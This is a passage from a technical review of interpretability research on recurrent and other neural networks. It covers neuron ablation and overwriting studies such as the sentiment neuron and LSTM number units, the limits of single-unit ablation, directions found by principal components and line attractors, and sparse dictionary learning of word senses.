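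To find out which neurons the model used, Antverg and Belinkov changed the neurons' values and checked whether the predicted word changed only in the intended property, as when "makes" becomes "made". For Spanish grammatical number in the last layer, changing 80 neurons chosen by Probeless had this effect in 40 per cent of predictions. Changing 140 neurons chosen by the Gaussian method had it in only 16 per cent, although that method had done best at choosing small sets of neurons for a probe.

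However, the comparison was biased towards Probeless, because the intervention moved each neuron in proportion to the difference between its two averages, the same quantity Probeless uses to rank neurons. The neurons it ranked highest therefore tended to move furthest. The experiments also used transformers, whose coordinates have less reason to be meaningful than LSTM cells, so the effect sizes may not carry over to LSTMs. But the objection to scoring a ranking with its own classifier applies to any network.

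The weights of a linear model can also be a misleading measure of importance when its inputs vary on different scales, as Du, Liu and Hu (2018) warn in *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning*. A neuron whose activation ranges from −0.1 to 0.1 needs ten times the weight of one that ranges from −1 to 1 to have the same effect.

A unit can detect one feature perfectly and still respond to another. In the rotated two-unit memory described earlier, unit 2 has a value of 0.8 or 1.4 inside a quotation and 0 or 0.6 outside, so a threshold of 0.7 detects every quotation. A threshold of −0.1 on unit 1 detects every plural subject. A study that scored the units separately would report one quotation unit and one plural unit, although both units respond to both features.

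### How close these studies came to directions

A linear classifier takes a weighted sum of the units' activations, so its weights define a direction. Hupkes and colleagues were therefore looking for directions in 2017, though they described them as hypotheses about what the network computes. They argued that because the output layer is linear in the hidden state, a linear classifier should be able to find the information the output depends on. They did not extend this argument to the gates, which affect the output only after a multiplication and a nonlinear function.

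Ming and colleagues also found that, in a 50-unit GRU trained to classify Yelp reviews, the words "worst" and "excellent" produced nearly opposite responses across the units. One would expect this if the network stored sentiment along a single direction, with bad at one end and good at the other. They presented the result as a comparison of two words, though, and continued to group units.

Dalvi and colleagues found a direction for each label and then ranked its coordinates. Their stated aim was to explain individual neurons, and that aim remained common. In *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018) isolated single LSTM cells from a trained network and fed them artificial signals, which removed the interactions through which cells could share information. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) still described neuron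 analysis as a recent branch of research in their survey, *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*.

None of these studies proposed anything like superposition in a recurrent network. Hupkes and colleagues noted that a cell can encode several features, but a rotation alone can produce that, without superposition. In their survey, Du and colleagues call neurons in image networks "multifaceted", but their example is a neuron that responds to both human and animal faces, which are related. On recurrent networks, they say only that it is hard to assign a meaning to most units.

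The probes also needed labels to find a direction. Hupkes and colleagues could test for a running total because they had already thought of it, but they would have missed a feature that nobody had named. Co-clustering and correlation between models worked without labels, but they identified groups of units or single units. To find unnamed directions, researchers needed a method that searched for combinations of units without using labels.

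## What happened when units were removed or overwritten

Researchers can ablate a unit or overwrite it. Ablation fixes the unit at zero or at its average value, so it no longer depends on the input. Overwriting sets it to a chosen value, such as the one it usually has when the sentence's subject is plural. Between 2017 and 2019, three groups tried one or both methods on LSTMs trained on text.

### The sentiment neuron

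Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a language model on 82 million Amazon product reviews, which contained more than 38 billion bytes of text. The model was a multiplicative LSTM with a single layer of 4,096 units. In this variant of the LSTM, the current input rescales the recurrent signal before that signal reaches the gates. The model was trained only to predict the next byte, which in English text is usually one character, and was not given the star ratings.

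To test what the network had learned, Radford and colleagues ran it over labelled reviews and recorded the cell state at the end of each one. They then trained a logistic regression, which puts a weighted sum through a squashing function, to predict from those 4,096 numbers whether the review was positive. They added an L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of the weights and pushes most of them to zero. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the classifier used surprisingly few units, and one of them was highly predictive by itself.

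A simple threshold on that unit classified 92.30 per cent of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for the classifier with all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues took the small gap as a sign that the unit held almost all the sentiment information the model retained.

The small gap between using the sentiment neuron alone and using all the units shows that the other units add little to it, but they might do just as well without it. If two units carry the same information, either one will do about as well as both together. The L1 penalty also tends to hide copies, because once a classifier has weight on the clearest unit, adding weight to units that repeat it increases the penalty and improves the predictions little.

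In their other experiment, they overwrote the unit's value, holding it at +1 or −1 at every step while the model wrote reviews. The samples were mostly enthusiastic at +1 and mostly complaints at −1. Some of the negative samples still contained praise. One opens with "Great little item" and then complains that it is hard to attach to a crib. Radford and colleagues suggest that this may be because the training data contained more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

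So the unit influences the text the network generates. The size of the effect is unclear because the paper prints random samples without counting how many had the intended sentiment. It also doesn't report comparing this with overwriting another unit or a mixture of units.

### Sentiment outside the sentiment neuron

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, took the released network and removed the sentiment neuron from the classifier's inputs. They then trained the classifier again on four sets of reviews, three of them made up of short texts:

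| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB (full length) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Removing the sentiment neuron lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points, and accuracy rose slightly on the Stanford data. On every dataset, the other 4,095 units together were more accurate than the neuron alone. IMDB, the dataset behind the original claim, was the most favourable to the neuron. Its accuracy there was within a point of that of all 4,096 units, but it was at least three points lower on each set of short texts.

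Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on 100 randomly chosen units each, and most were more accurate than the sentiment neuron alone. Only about one in 41 such draws includes the sentiment neuron, so its presence can't explain the result. They also removed units in order of weight, largest first, and accuracy stayed above the sentiment neuron's until only about 100 units were left. The sentiment neuron is still exceptional, since it takes about 100 ordinary units to match it.

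When they retrained the language model, a strongly predictive unit appeared again, this time with the opposite sign. Nvidia's reproduction had given the same result. The sign is arbitrary, as expected from the symmetries of the LSTM, but the appearance of such a unit was evidently not an accident of one training run.

However, Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from a classifier and left the language model intact. The sentiment neuron stayed active while the model read each review, and every other unit's gates could respond to it at the next step. Some of the sentiment information in the other units may therefore have come from it. Neither paper reports testing whether the language model needs the unit by holding it at zero while the model reads and measuring how much worse the model's predictions become.

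It is also unclear what a unit's value at the end of a review represents. Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test example, and the classifier that used the whole final state fell to 52.17 per cent accuracy on the Stanford data. When they used the average of the cell state over the text instead, accuracy was 89.13 per cent. The final state evidently depends heavily on the last few words, which fits Radford and colleagues' description of their unit as a running estimate of *local* sentiment.

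### Two units that carry grammatical number

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) removed units from the network itself. They used the 1,300-unit model, trained on Wikipedia text, that Giulianelli and colleagues had probed.

In their agreement task, the network reads the start of a sentence, such as "the boy near the cars", and the researchers compare the probabilities it gives to "greets" and "greet". It scores a point if the correct form is more probable, so guessing would give 50 per cent. They generated sentences from seven templates, with 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns, so they could vary the distance to the verb separately from whether the attractor was singular or plural.

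They then fixed each of the 1,300 units at zero, one at a time, and repeated the task. Only two units, both in the second layer, consistently brought accuracy down to around chance on the hard sentences:

| Start of the sentence | Intact network | Without unit 988 | Without unit 776 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy | 100% | little change | little change |
| the boy near the car | 99.2% | little change | little change |
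| the boy near the cars | 87.2% | 54.2% | little change |
| the boys near the car | 92.0% | little change | 48.0% |
| the boys near the cars | 99.0% | little change | 78.3% |

"Little change" here means a loss of less than 10 per cent. Removing unit 988 hurt only sentences with a singular subject, and removing unit 776 hurt only those with a plural one, so Lakretz and colleagues called them the singular unit and the plural unit. On natural sentences from an existing test set, removing the plural unit lowered accuracy from 93.9 to 75.3 per cent, but removing the singular unit made little difference, so testing on those sentences alone would not have revealed the singular unit's role.

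These units use their gates to store number. When the network reads a singular subject, the singular unit's forget gate drops and its input gate opens, so a new value replaces the old one. Over the following words, the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate near 0, which keeps the second noun from overwriting the value. The output gate opens just before the verb. The unit's output weights have one sign for singular verb forms and the opposite sign for plural ones, so its value raises the probability of the correct form. This closely matches the scheme that Karpathy and colleagues had sketched for a quotation cell, except that the input gate stays partly open on the word right after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, in which the second noun carries the number.

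The gates can behave this way only if something in the network tracks whether the main verb is still to come. To find it, Lakretz and colleagues trained a regression to predict how deeply each word is nested in the sentence's grammatical structure, then examined the units with unusually large regression weights. The activity of one such unit, 1150, rises from the subject to the main verb and then drops abruptly, even when a relative clause with its own verb comes in between. Its connections to the forget gates of both number units are exceptionally positive and those to their input gates exceptionally negative, so its activity pushes both units to keep their values and block new input. Few studies of LSTMs from this period traced how one unit's activity affects another's gates through the weights.

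The network could still handle short sentences after losing either number unit, so it had to store number somewhere else as well. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the subject's number from the cell states of all the other units at the moment the network read the subject. The classifier still worked a few words later, but its predictions reversed around an attractor, because the other units encoded the number of the latest noun. This reversal would help explain why the accuracy of Giulianelli and colleagues' probe fell below chance after attractors.

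Ten of these short-range units had output weights that separated singular from plural verbs, much like those of the two long-range units. Removing all ten reduced accuracy on the easy sentences more than removing random sets of ten did. The network thus used two specialised units to track whether the subject was singular or plural past other nouns, and a larger group to track the same information only until the next noun.

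Lakretz and colleagues report that their key findings held when they retrained the model from different random starts and with different settings. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) then repeated the analysis on an Italian LSTM and again found a very small set of specialised units. If so few units carry number over long distances, the researchers reasoned, the network should be unable to track two distant subjects at once. In a sentence like "The boys that the father under the tree watches know the farmers", "boys" would already occupy the mechanism, so the network should fail on "watches". Its accuracy on such inner verbs did fall below chance. This was a harder test of the mechanism than fitting known errors, because nobody had yet looked for these. Italian speakers also made more errors on the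 inner verbs, but stayed above chance.

### Erasing and overwriting translation neurons

Lakretz and colleagues started with a behaviour they wanted to explain, whereas Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, first looked for important units without choosing a property. They trained 18 LSTM models on United Nations documents. Fifteen translated English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, with three models per language, and the other three only copied English. The researchers assumed that if a property matters, separately trained models will each learn it.

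They ranked the 500 units in the top layer of each model's encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, in three ways. The first was the highest-correlation ranking that Dalvi and colleagues also used. The second found each unit's best match in every other model and took the weakest of those matches, so a unit ranked highly only if every model had a similar unit. The third measured how well a weighted combination of all the units in another model could predict the unit. A fourth method, SVCCA, ranked directions instead of units. It finds the weighted combinations of units in two models that correlate most strongly with each other.

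The researchers then set units to zero during translation and measured the drop in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a reference translation. In an English–Spanish model, erasing the top 50 units lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while erasing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 2 or 3. Erasing just five of the top SVCCA directions lowered it by 15 points.

Removing five directions therefore did about as much damage as removing 50 units. This is an early sign that directions can describe the information an LSTM uses more compactly than units can. But Bau and colleagues found that the top directions mostly identified specific words, and a system without that information will translate badly. The result doesn't show that grammatical properties are also easier to find along directions. Brackets, at least, seemed to have dedicated units. In one English–Chinese model, the best unit for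 detecting text inside brackets had an F1 score of 0.76 (F1 measures accuracy from 0 to 1), and the next best scored 0.38.

For the overwriting experiments, Bau and colleagues chose the encoder units that best predicted the tense, number or gender of the translated word, and moved those units towards the values typical of the opposite property. They counted a success when the translated word had the desired property. Overwriting a single unit changed past tense to present for 67 per cent of words, and present to past for 49 per cent. The best success rates were 37 per cent for number and 21 per cent for gender, both with five units. Changing more units didn't help.

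Overwriting the unit clearly affected tense, but it often removed one tense without putting the other in its place. Of 3,235 words that should have gone from present to past, only 256 stayed in the present, but another 1,363 ended up matched to no word with a tense.

Bau and colleagues conjecture that number and gender are harder to control than tense because they are more distributed. Gender may also be harder to control because a Spanish noun usually has a fixed gender, so the system can often change the gender only by choosing a different noun. In one of their examples, the translation of "Questions relating to information" switched between the masculine "Temas relativos" and the feminine "Cuestiones relativas". Where no such synonym exists, the intervention may fail regardless of how the network stores gender.

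Some of the printed examples also used extreme values. The value of a unit in an LSTM's hidden state always lies between −1 and 1, but Bau and colleagues set units to −20 to change tense in French and to −50 in Chinese. An effect at −50 shows that the translation depends on the unit in some way, but it is weak evidence of what the unit does at its normal values.

### Whether selective units matter more

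If a few units are easy to interpret, one might expect the network to depend on them more than on the rest. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested a version of this idea on image classifiers. For each unit they compared its average activation on the class that excites it most, `μ_max`, with its average on all other classes, `μ_rest`:

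```
selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)
```

Selectivity is 1 for a unit that is active for only one class and 0 for a unit that is equally active for all of them. The researchers then removed units one at a time and measured the damage. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, selectivity and damage were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage, though most of this effect came from the early layers. In a 50-layer network trained on the much larger ImageNet, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others.

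The researchers' employer, DeepMind (2018), summarised this by saying that interpretable neurons are "no more important than confusing neurons". The experiments support a narrower claim, because they included no recurrent network and measured selectivity for the network's output classes. A quotation cell is selective for a feature of the input, and Morcos and colleagues state that they did not measure feature selectivity.

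Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, raised a different objection, that average accuracy is the wrong measure of damage. When they removed a unit that responded to beds from a network that recognises 365 kinds of place, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy dropped by 15 per cent on bedrooms and 23 per cent on youth hostels. Across units, they confirmed that selectivity is a poor guide to the overall loss of accuracy, but found it a good guide to the largest loss on any single class.

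The classes that lost the most accuracy matched what the unit detected, which wouldn't happen by luck. The size of the largest loss is weaker evidence, because some classes lose accuracy by luck and the largest of 365 losses will always look somewhat dramatic. The LSTM's singular unit shows the same pattern. Removing it has little effect on a mixed test set but a severe effect on the sentences that depend on it.

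### What an ablation can and cannot show

Suppose two units each add 3 to a score, and the logistic function turns the score into the probability of the right answer. The probability is 0.998 with both units in place, 0.953 with one removed, and 0.5 with both removed. Together the units account for all of the network's ability to do better than chance, but removing either one alone lowers the probability by less than five percentage points. Someone who removes one unit at a time may therefore decide that neither matters.

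Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls this overdetermination and compares it to two people throwing rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so removing one throw would not have changed the outcome. Mueller distinguishes this from preemption, in which a backup component has an effect only once the main one is gone. Mueller had examples of preemption in large language models, but no clear case yet of simultaneous overdetermination.

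In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons in the transformer Llama-3.1-8B that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them does almost no damage, but removing all six drastically changes the predictions, even though the layers involved contain 86,016 neurons. A search that removes one neuron at a time, like that of Lakretz and colleagues, could easily miss all six.

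Redundancy is only one possible reason for a small effect. The effect can also depend on which words are tested. *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, a 2020 study of a word-level LSTM, removed ten "integrator" units that seemed to accumulate information over long stretches of text. This did less harm than removing ten random units across all words, but more harm at the last word of a sentence, where long-range information should matter most. Effects can also cancel. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports that in a model with 250,880 neurons, the median effect of removing one was smaller than the effect of rounding errors. It attributes this mainly to neurons whose effects offset one another. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that components that seem to compensate for a removed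 one were often already opposing it before the removal.

The effect of removing a unit also depends on the value that replaces its activation. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activation did more damage than fixing them at zero. Mueller considers zero hard to justify unless it is the unit's normal resting value. Zero is roughly the resting value of the singular unit, because its input gate opens only for singular subjects. That would explain why setting the unit to zero hardly affected sentences with plural subjects.

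If removing a unit has a large effect on one feature, the network uses the unit for that feature, but it may use the unit for others too. In the rotated two-unit memory described earlier, an open quotation adds (0.6, 0.8) and a plural subject adds (−0.8, 0.6). If the network reads the quotation by weighting the units 0.6 and 0.8, removing unit 2 cuts the reading from 1 to 0.36 when only a quotation is present. The same removal cuts the plural reading from 1 to 0.64 when only a plural subject is present, so a researcher who tested only quotations would be wrong to call unit 2 a quotation unit.

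*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that disabling as few as three neurons can make a language model with billions of parameters fail at everything. That failure doesn't show what the three neurons represent. Lakretz and colleagues had better grounds for naming units 776 and 988, since the gates, the output weights and the split between singular and plural were all consistent with those names. But they reported the effects of removal only on agreement tasks, so the units could have had other functions that those tasks didn't reveal.

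Mueller recommends both removing a component when it is active and injecting its activity when it is not. None of the three LSTM studies did both to the same units. Radford and colleagues only overwrote the sentiment neuron, and Lakretz and colleagues only removed the number units. Bau and colleagues did both, but they removed units ranked by agreement between models and overwrote units chosen because they predicted a property.

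*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) argues for removing a feature's direction rather than a single unit. In the network it studied, ablating one readable unit barely changed the predictions, because training had spread each feature over many units. Removing the direction takes the feature out of all of them at once. For the LSTM trained on Amazon reviews, that would mean removing the sentiment direction from the whole 4,096-unit state at every step, then checking whether the model could still write an angry review.

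## Directions and sparse dictionaries before 2020

Researchers had found directions in recurrent networks by 1991, six years before the first LSTM paper. By 2016, some were splitting activation vectors into sparse sums of directions. Most of this work came before or during the studies of single LSTM cells.

### Grammatical number along a principal component

Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, trained a simple recurrent network with 70 hidden units to predict the next word of artificial sentences. The vocabulary had only 23 items, but the grammar allowed relative clauses inside one another, and every verb had to agree with its subject. In "boys who Mary chases feed cats", the network has to remember the plural "boys" past a singular subject and its verb. On new sentences, its predictions had an average cosine of 0.85 with the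 actual probabilities of the next word. (The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are orthogonal.)

Elman expected the important dimensions to span multiple hidden units, so he looked for them with principal component analysis. This method rotates the axes of the activation space. The first new axis points in the direction along which the activation vectors vary most. The second is at right angles to the first and captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on up to the 70th.

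The second component tracked whether the main subject was singular or plural. Elman compared "boy who boys chase chases boy" with "boys who boys chase chase boy". Their values on this component differed throughout the identical relative clause and converged at the main verb, after which the subject's number no longer matters. Other components separated nouns from verbs, and verbs that require an object from those that cannot take one. In the plane of the first and eleventh components, a relative clause followed much the same path as a main clause but shifted to one side. This shift let the network record how deeply a clause was nested, though the record degraded after about three levels.

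A direction in Elman's network therefore carried grammatical number across another clause 28 years before Lakretz and colleagues traced the same function to two LSTM units. The findings are compatible, because only the LSTM has gates that favour keeping a value in one cell. Elman's evidence is weaker, though, because he showed the number component on four sentences and did not test whether changing the state along it changed the predicted verb. He also picked it by inspection from 70 components, and one of that many may separate a few sentences by chance.

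Elman also argued against giving each concept its own unit, because a network has a fixed number of units and language is open-ended. This is close to the idea that a network might need to represent more features than it has units. But his method could not have revealed more features than units, because 70 units have at most 70 principal components, all at right angles to one another.

### Word offsets from a recurrent language model

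Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found directions that stand for relations between words, such as singular and plural. They took their word vectors from a recurrent language model trained on 320 million words of broadcast news. The model updates its hidden layer like this:

```
s(t) = f(U w(t) + W s(t-1))
```

The vector `w(t)` has a single 1, in the current word's position, so multiplying it by `U` picks out one column of `U`. Mikolov and colleagues used these columns as word vectors. They are the recurrent network's input weights, not its running state, so "apple" has the same vector in every sentence. Each number in the vector is what the word adds to the input of one hidden unit.

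They noticed that the vector for "apple" minus the vector for "apples" was roughly equal to the vector for "car" minus the vector for "cars". This suggested a way to answer questions such as "*see* is to *saw* as *return* is to what?" They subtracted the vector for "see" from the vector for "saw", added the vector for "return", and chose the word whose vector had the highest cosine with the result. On 8,000 grammatical questions of this kind, 640-number vectors gave the right answer 34.7 per cent of the time, and 1,600-number vectors combined from several systems did so 39.6 per cent of the time. Guessing from the vocabulary of 82,000 words would almost never succeed. The method answered 62.2 per cent of verb questions correctly, but only 23.9 per cent of adjective questions.

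It is tempting to conclude that the network had a past-tense direction. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, gave a simpler account of the arithmetic. If all the word vectors have length 1, ranking a candidate word *w* by its cosine with saw − see + return gives the same order as ranking it by this sum:

```
cos(w, saw) − cos(w, see) + cos(w, return)
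```

The method therefore looks for a word that is similar to "saw" and "return" but not to "see". It also excludes the three words in the question from the possible answers, because it could otherwise choose "return" itself whenever the offset is short.

Levy and Goldberg tested the direction alone by looking for the word whose offset from the third word pointed most nearly the same way as the offset between the first two. They used word2vec, a later method that learns word vectors without a recurrent network. On the questions from 2013, excluding those with rare words, accuracy fell from 54.0 to 9.3 per cent. They explain that the direction from "man" to "woman", applied to "king", may lead to feminine words unrelated to royalty. Much of the original method's success therefore depends on the answer being close to the third word.

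Levy and Goldberg also built vectors directly from counts of neighbouring words, so every coordinate has a known meaning, such as "the next word is *banknote*". Using the original method with these vectors, they answered only 29.0 per cent of the questions correctly. When they multiplied and divided the three similarities instead of adding and subtracting them, the count vectors reached 56.8 per cent and word2vec 59.1 per cent. They concluded that training a network preserves patterns already in the text's word counts and does not discover new ones. Regular offsets between word vectors are therefore weak evidence about what a recurrent network computes as it processes text.

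### Sentiment along a line of fixed points

Another line of research looked for directions in how a network's state moves. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, treated a trained recurrent network as a dynamical system, a rule that moves the network's whole state vector through space one step at a time. They looked for *fixed points*, where the state stays still, and slow points, where it barely moves. Near these points, a linear system can approximate the network and is much easier to analyse. The journal version, *Opening the black box* (2013), demonstrates this on networks trained to work as a three-bit memory, a sine-wave generator and a two-point moving average.

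In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) used the technique on LSTMs, GRUs and two other types of recurrent network, which they trained on three datasets to classify reviews as positive or negative. They noted that most units in earlier studies had no clear meaning and that focusing on the few interpretable ones could be misleading, so they tried to interpret the whole state.

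In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, two or three principal components explained about 90 per cent of the variance in the network's state. The states of an untrained network spread over many more dimensions. As the trained network read a review, words such as "amazing" pushed its state in one direction, words such as "horrible" pushed it in the opposite direction, and neutral words had little effect.

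To find out why the state stayed where the words had pushed it, Maheswaranathan and colleagues searched for fixed points under zero input:

```
h* ≈ F(h*, 0)
```

`F` is one complete update of the network. The search for fixed points started from many states the network had visited and adjusted each state `h` to minimise the squared difference between `h` and `F(h, 0)`. This gave about 500 approximate fixed points for each architecture. In the Yelp LSTM, the points lay along a single curve whose main direction was aligned with the weights that produce the network's output.

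Near a fixed point, a small deviation Δh changes approximately as follows:

```
Δh_t = J_rec Δh_(t-1) + J_inp x_t
```

`J_rec` gives the rate at which each unit's next value changes with every unit's current value, and `J_inp` gives the rate at which it changes with the incoming word. `J_rec` multiplies a deviation along one of its eigenvectors by a number λ. After *n* words, a share λⁿ of the deviation remains, so it fades to about 37 per cent after 1/|ln λ| words, which is 9.5 words if λ is 0.9 and about 1,000 if λ is 0.999. In the Yelp LSTM, a deviation took about 1,000 words to fade this much along the slowest direction and about 100 along the next two. The average review had about 175 words, so only a few directions could carry information from its start to its end.

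Maheswaranathan and colleagues call this an approximate *line attractor*. A state away from the line quickly returns to it, but a state on the line stays there until an informative word moves it along the line. The position on the line is a running total of the evidence. A single LSTM cell whose gates hold its value behaves in much the same way, and its line runs along the cell's axis. The 2019 paper does not report how evenly the line's direction was spread over the units, so its results do not rule out a single unit that carries a large share of the sentiment information, like the one Radford and colleagues found.

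The analysis also distinguishes two directions. The left eigenvector, which aligned with the difference between positive and negative words, determines how much of a word's effect the network retains. The right eigenvector, which aligned with the line of fixed points, is the direction in which that retained effect moves the state. The two directions can differ, so a vector that is good for detecting sentiment in the input is not necessarily the one to add to the state to change the predicted sentiment.

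The linear approximation predicted the LSTM's next state with an error of about 10 per cent. These errors accumulated over a whole review, so the linearised network classified much worse than the original. The researchers still concluded that in nearly all cases the networks were mainly counting positive and negative words. Consistent with this, a classifier that ignores word order scored 93.4 per cent on Yelp, against 95.1 per cent for the LSTM, and beat all four recurrent networks on IMDB. But counting words cannot explain how a network handles "not bad". The follow-up, *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020), examined a GRU trained on an artificial task in which "not" affected the next four steps and "extremely" only the next word. This network also had a line attractor, along with faster-fading modes for the two modifiers.

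The task made a single line likely. A network that outputs one score needs only one running total, and training does not reward it for storing anything else for long. With more categories, it needs more totals. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes the pattern for *N* categories as a simplex with *N* − 1 dimensions, so three categories would give a triangle. An LSTM language model has to predict every word in its vocabulary, so there is no reason to expect two or three components to describe its memory.

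### From principal components to dictionaries

Principal component analysis can fail to find the feature directions even when a network has only two features. In the rotated two-unit memory described earlier, suppose open quotations and plural subjects are independent and equally common. The state then varies by the same amount in every direction of the plane, so the method cannot distinguish the two feature directions from any other pair at right angles. It also tends to miss rare features because they add little variance. A feature present 1 per cent of the time at strength 1 has a variance of about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for a feature present half the time.

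Dictionary learning finds a set of directions, called *atoms*, such that every vector is approximately a sum of only a few of them. The atoms don't have to be at right angles, and there can be more of them than dimensions. Researchers in image processing had used such methods for years. *Image Denoising Via Learned Dictionaries and Sparse representations* (Elad, 2006) lists examples going back to work by Field and Olshausen in 1996.

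Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings*, state the problem for a matrix `Z` in which each row is one activation vector:

```
minimise  ‖EU − Z‖²
with      at most k nonzero entries in each row of E
          every row of U of length 1
```

The rows of `U` are the atoms, and each row of `E` gives the amount of each atom in one vector. The length condition fixes the scale, since otherwise one could double an atom and halve its coefficients without changing the product `EU`.

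Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *K-SVD*, introduced the algorithm that the early interpretability studies used. It starts from an initial dictionary and alternates between two steps, which a tutorial, *Learning Sparsity*, sets out:

1. With the atoms fixed, find a few coefficients for each vector. The usual method is orthogonal matching pursuit. It picks the atom with the largest inner product with the vector, ignoring sign, and subtracts that atom's contribution. It then picks the best atom for what remains and refits all the coefficients chosen so far, until it has used *k* atoms.
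2. Update the atoms one at a time. For each atom, take only the vectors that use it and subtract what the other atoms contribute to them. A singular value decomposition then finds the one direction that best fits the remainder, along with new coefficients for it.

For a small example, let *k* be 1 and take three vectors in a two-unit memory. The current dictionary has atoms *a* = (0.6, 0.8), *b* = (−0.8, 0.6) and *c* = (0.96, −0.28). The first step computes these inner products:

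| Vector | With *a* | With *b* | With *c* | Atom chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 1.6) | 2 | 0 | 0.704 | *a* |
| (−0.8, 0.6) | 0 | 1 | −0.936 | *b* |
| (3, 0) | 1.8 | −2.4 | 2.88 | *c* |

The first two vectors are exactly 2*a* and 1*b*. The third is not a multiple of *c*, and its best approximation, 2.88*c* = (2.76, −0.81), leaves a squared error of 0.71. In the second step, only the third vector uses *c*, so the best new direction for *c* is that of the vector itself. Atom *c* becomes (1, 0), its coefficient becomes 3, and the error falls to zero. The dictionary now has three atoms in two dimensions. Unit 1 responds to all three and unit 2 to two, so neither unit alone would have revealed the atoms.

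The example depends on *k* being 1. If *k* were 2, any two of the atoms could reproduce every vector in the plane. The third vector equals 1.8*a* − 2.4*b*, so atom *c* would be unnecessary. Any other pair of non-parallel directions would work as well as *a* and *b*. A low reconstruction error is therefore evidence for a dictionary only when *k* is well below the number of dimensions. The same holds for sparse autoencoders, the small networks that later researchers trained for this kind of decomposition.

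### Word vectors as sums of senses

The word "tie" can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or a physical act, but a standard table of word vectors gives it only one vector. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016; journal version 2018), Arora, Li and colleagues proposed that this vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors its separate senses would have had.

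Their argument starts from a simplified model of text, in which a slowly changing topic vector makes some words more likely than others. Under this model, a word's vector is a fixed linear transformation of the average of the word vectors around it. The average over all occurrences of "tie" is the weighted sum of the averages for its senses, with each sense weighted by its frequency. Because the transformation is linear, the vector for "tie" combines the sense vectors with the same weights. If three-quarters of the occurrences referred to clothing and the rest to drawn matches, the vector for "tie" would be 0.75 times the clothing vector plus 0.25 times the match vector.

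To test whether the vectors for a word's senses add up to the word's own vector, Arora and colleagues chose random pairs of unrelated words, replaced both words in each pair with one invented word throughout the text, and trained a vector for it. With ten pairs, the new vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the predicted sums. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90 per cent of the vocabulary, the average was still above 0.7. This is good evidence that the senses add up, because the researchers knew the true components in advance.

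Recovering unknown senses is harder, because infinitely many sums produce the same vector. Arora and colleagues solved this by making different words share atoms, so the clothing sense of "tie" would use the same atom as "jacket". They ran k-SVD on 300-dimensional word vectors trained on Wikipedia, with about 2,000 atoms and at most five per word. For "tie", the words nearest its five atoms suggested clothing, league seasons, drawn matches, electrical wiring and opera singers. The opera atom is a mistake, and the researchers say the last one or two atoms for a word are often wrong.

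An atom's nearest words are weak evidence by themselves, however convincing they look, because of the effect that Bolukbasi and colleagues later demonstrated in BERT. Two other checks give stronger evidence. Arora and colleagues repeated the decomposition from different random starts, and a large share of the atoms reappeared almost unchanged. They also excluded about 100 atoms that seemed meaningless, because these atoms either had no nearby words or were used to represent a very large number of words.

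They also designed a test, similar to a police line-up, that presents a word with 20 lists of eight words each. Some lists describe the word's true senses and the others describe senses of other words. When the algorithm picked four lists, 65 per cent of its choices were correct, and it found 75 per cent of the true senses. Graduate students who were not native English speakers did about as well. But the algorithm scored each list using the full word vector as well as the atoms, so the result does not measure the atoms alone.

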